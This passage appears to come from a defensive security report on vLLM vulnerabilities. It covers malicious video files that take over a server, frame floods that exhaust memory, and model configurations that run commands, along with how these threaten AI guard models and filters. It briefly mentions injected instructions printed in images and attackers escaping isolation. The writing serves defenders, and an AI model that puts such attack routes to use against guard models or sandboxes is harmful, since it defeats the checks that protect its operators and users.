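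GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attacker sending a link to a malicious video to a server that runs a video model, and notes that vLLM requires no login by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker needs no account and no action by a user. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

Flaws like this can also affect input-side defences, because g has to decode a file to examine it. If a company had run a video guard model on a vulnerable version of vLLM, an attacker could have taken over the guard model's server before the model classified the video. A company that rents a closed model and leaves most decoding to the provider still takes on some of this risk when it installs its own filter.

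Images that are harmless individually can also cause problems in large numbers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes how one request containing thousands of video frames could make vLLM run out of memory and crash. A filter that checked each frame separately would flag none of them.

To control both problems, the company decodes each file in an isolated process that has a memory limit, no passwords and no network access, and passes only the resulting pixels to g and the model. It should also reject oversized requests before decoding them and keep detailed error messages away from users. An attacker who takes over the isolated process gains little unless they find a second flaw that lets them escape from it. Isolation does not protect against an instruction printed on the invoice, because the instruction remains in the pixels.

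Downloaded models can carry similar risks. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes an earlier vLLM flaw in which loading a third-party model's configuration was enough to let an attacker run commands on the computer. A company that downloads a model to test it for backdoors should therefore load it in isolation too.

Companies also have to install fixes, and this can take longer than the developer's announcement suggests because other products include the same software. The vLLM developers had fixed the image flaw by the time NVD published it in early February 2026, but Red Hat, which sells several products that contain vLLM, added three more security advisories to the NVD record at the end of June.
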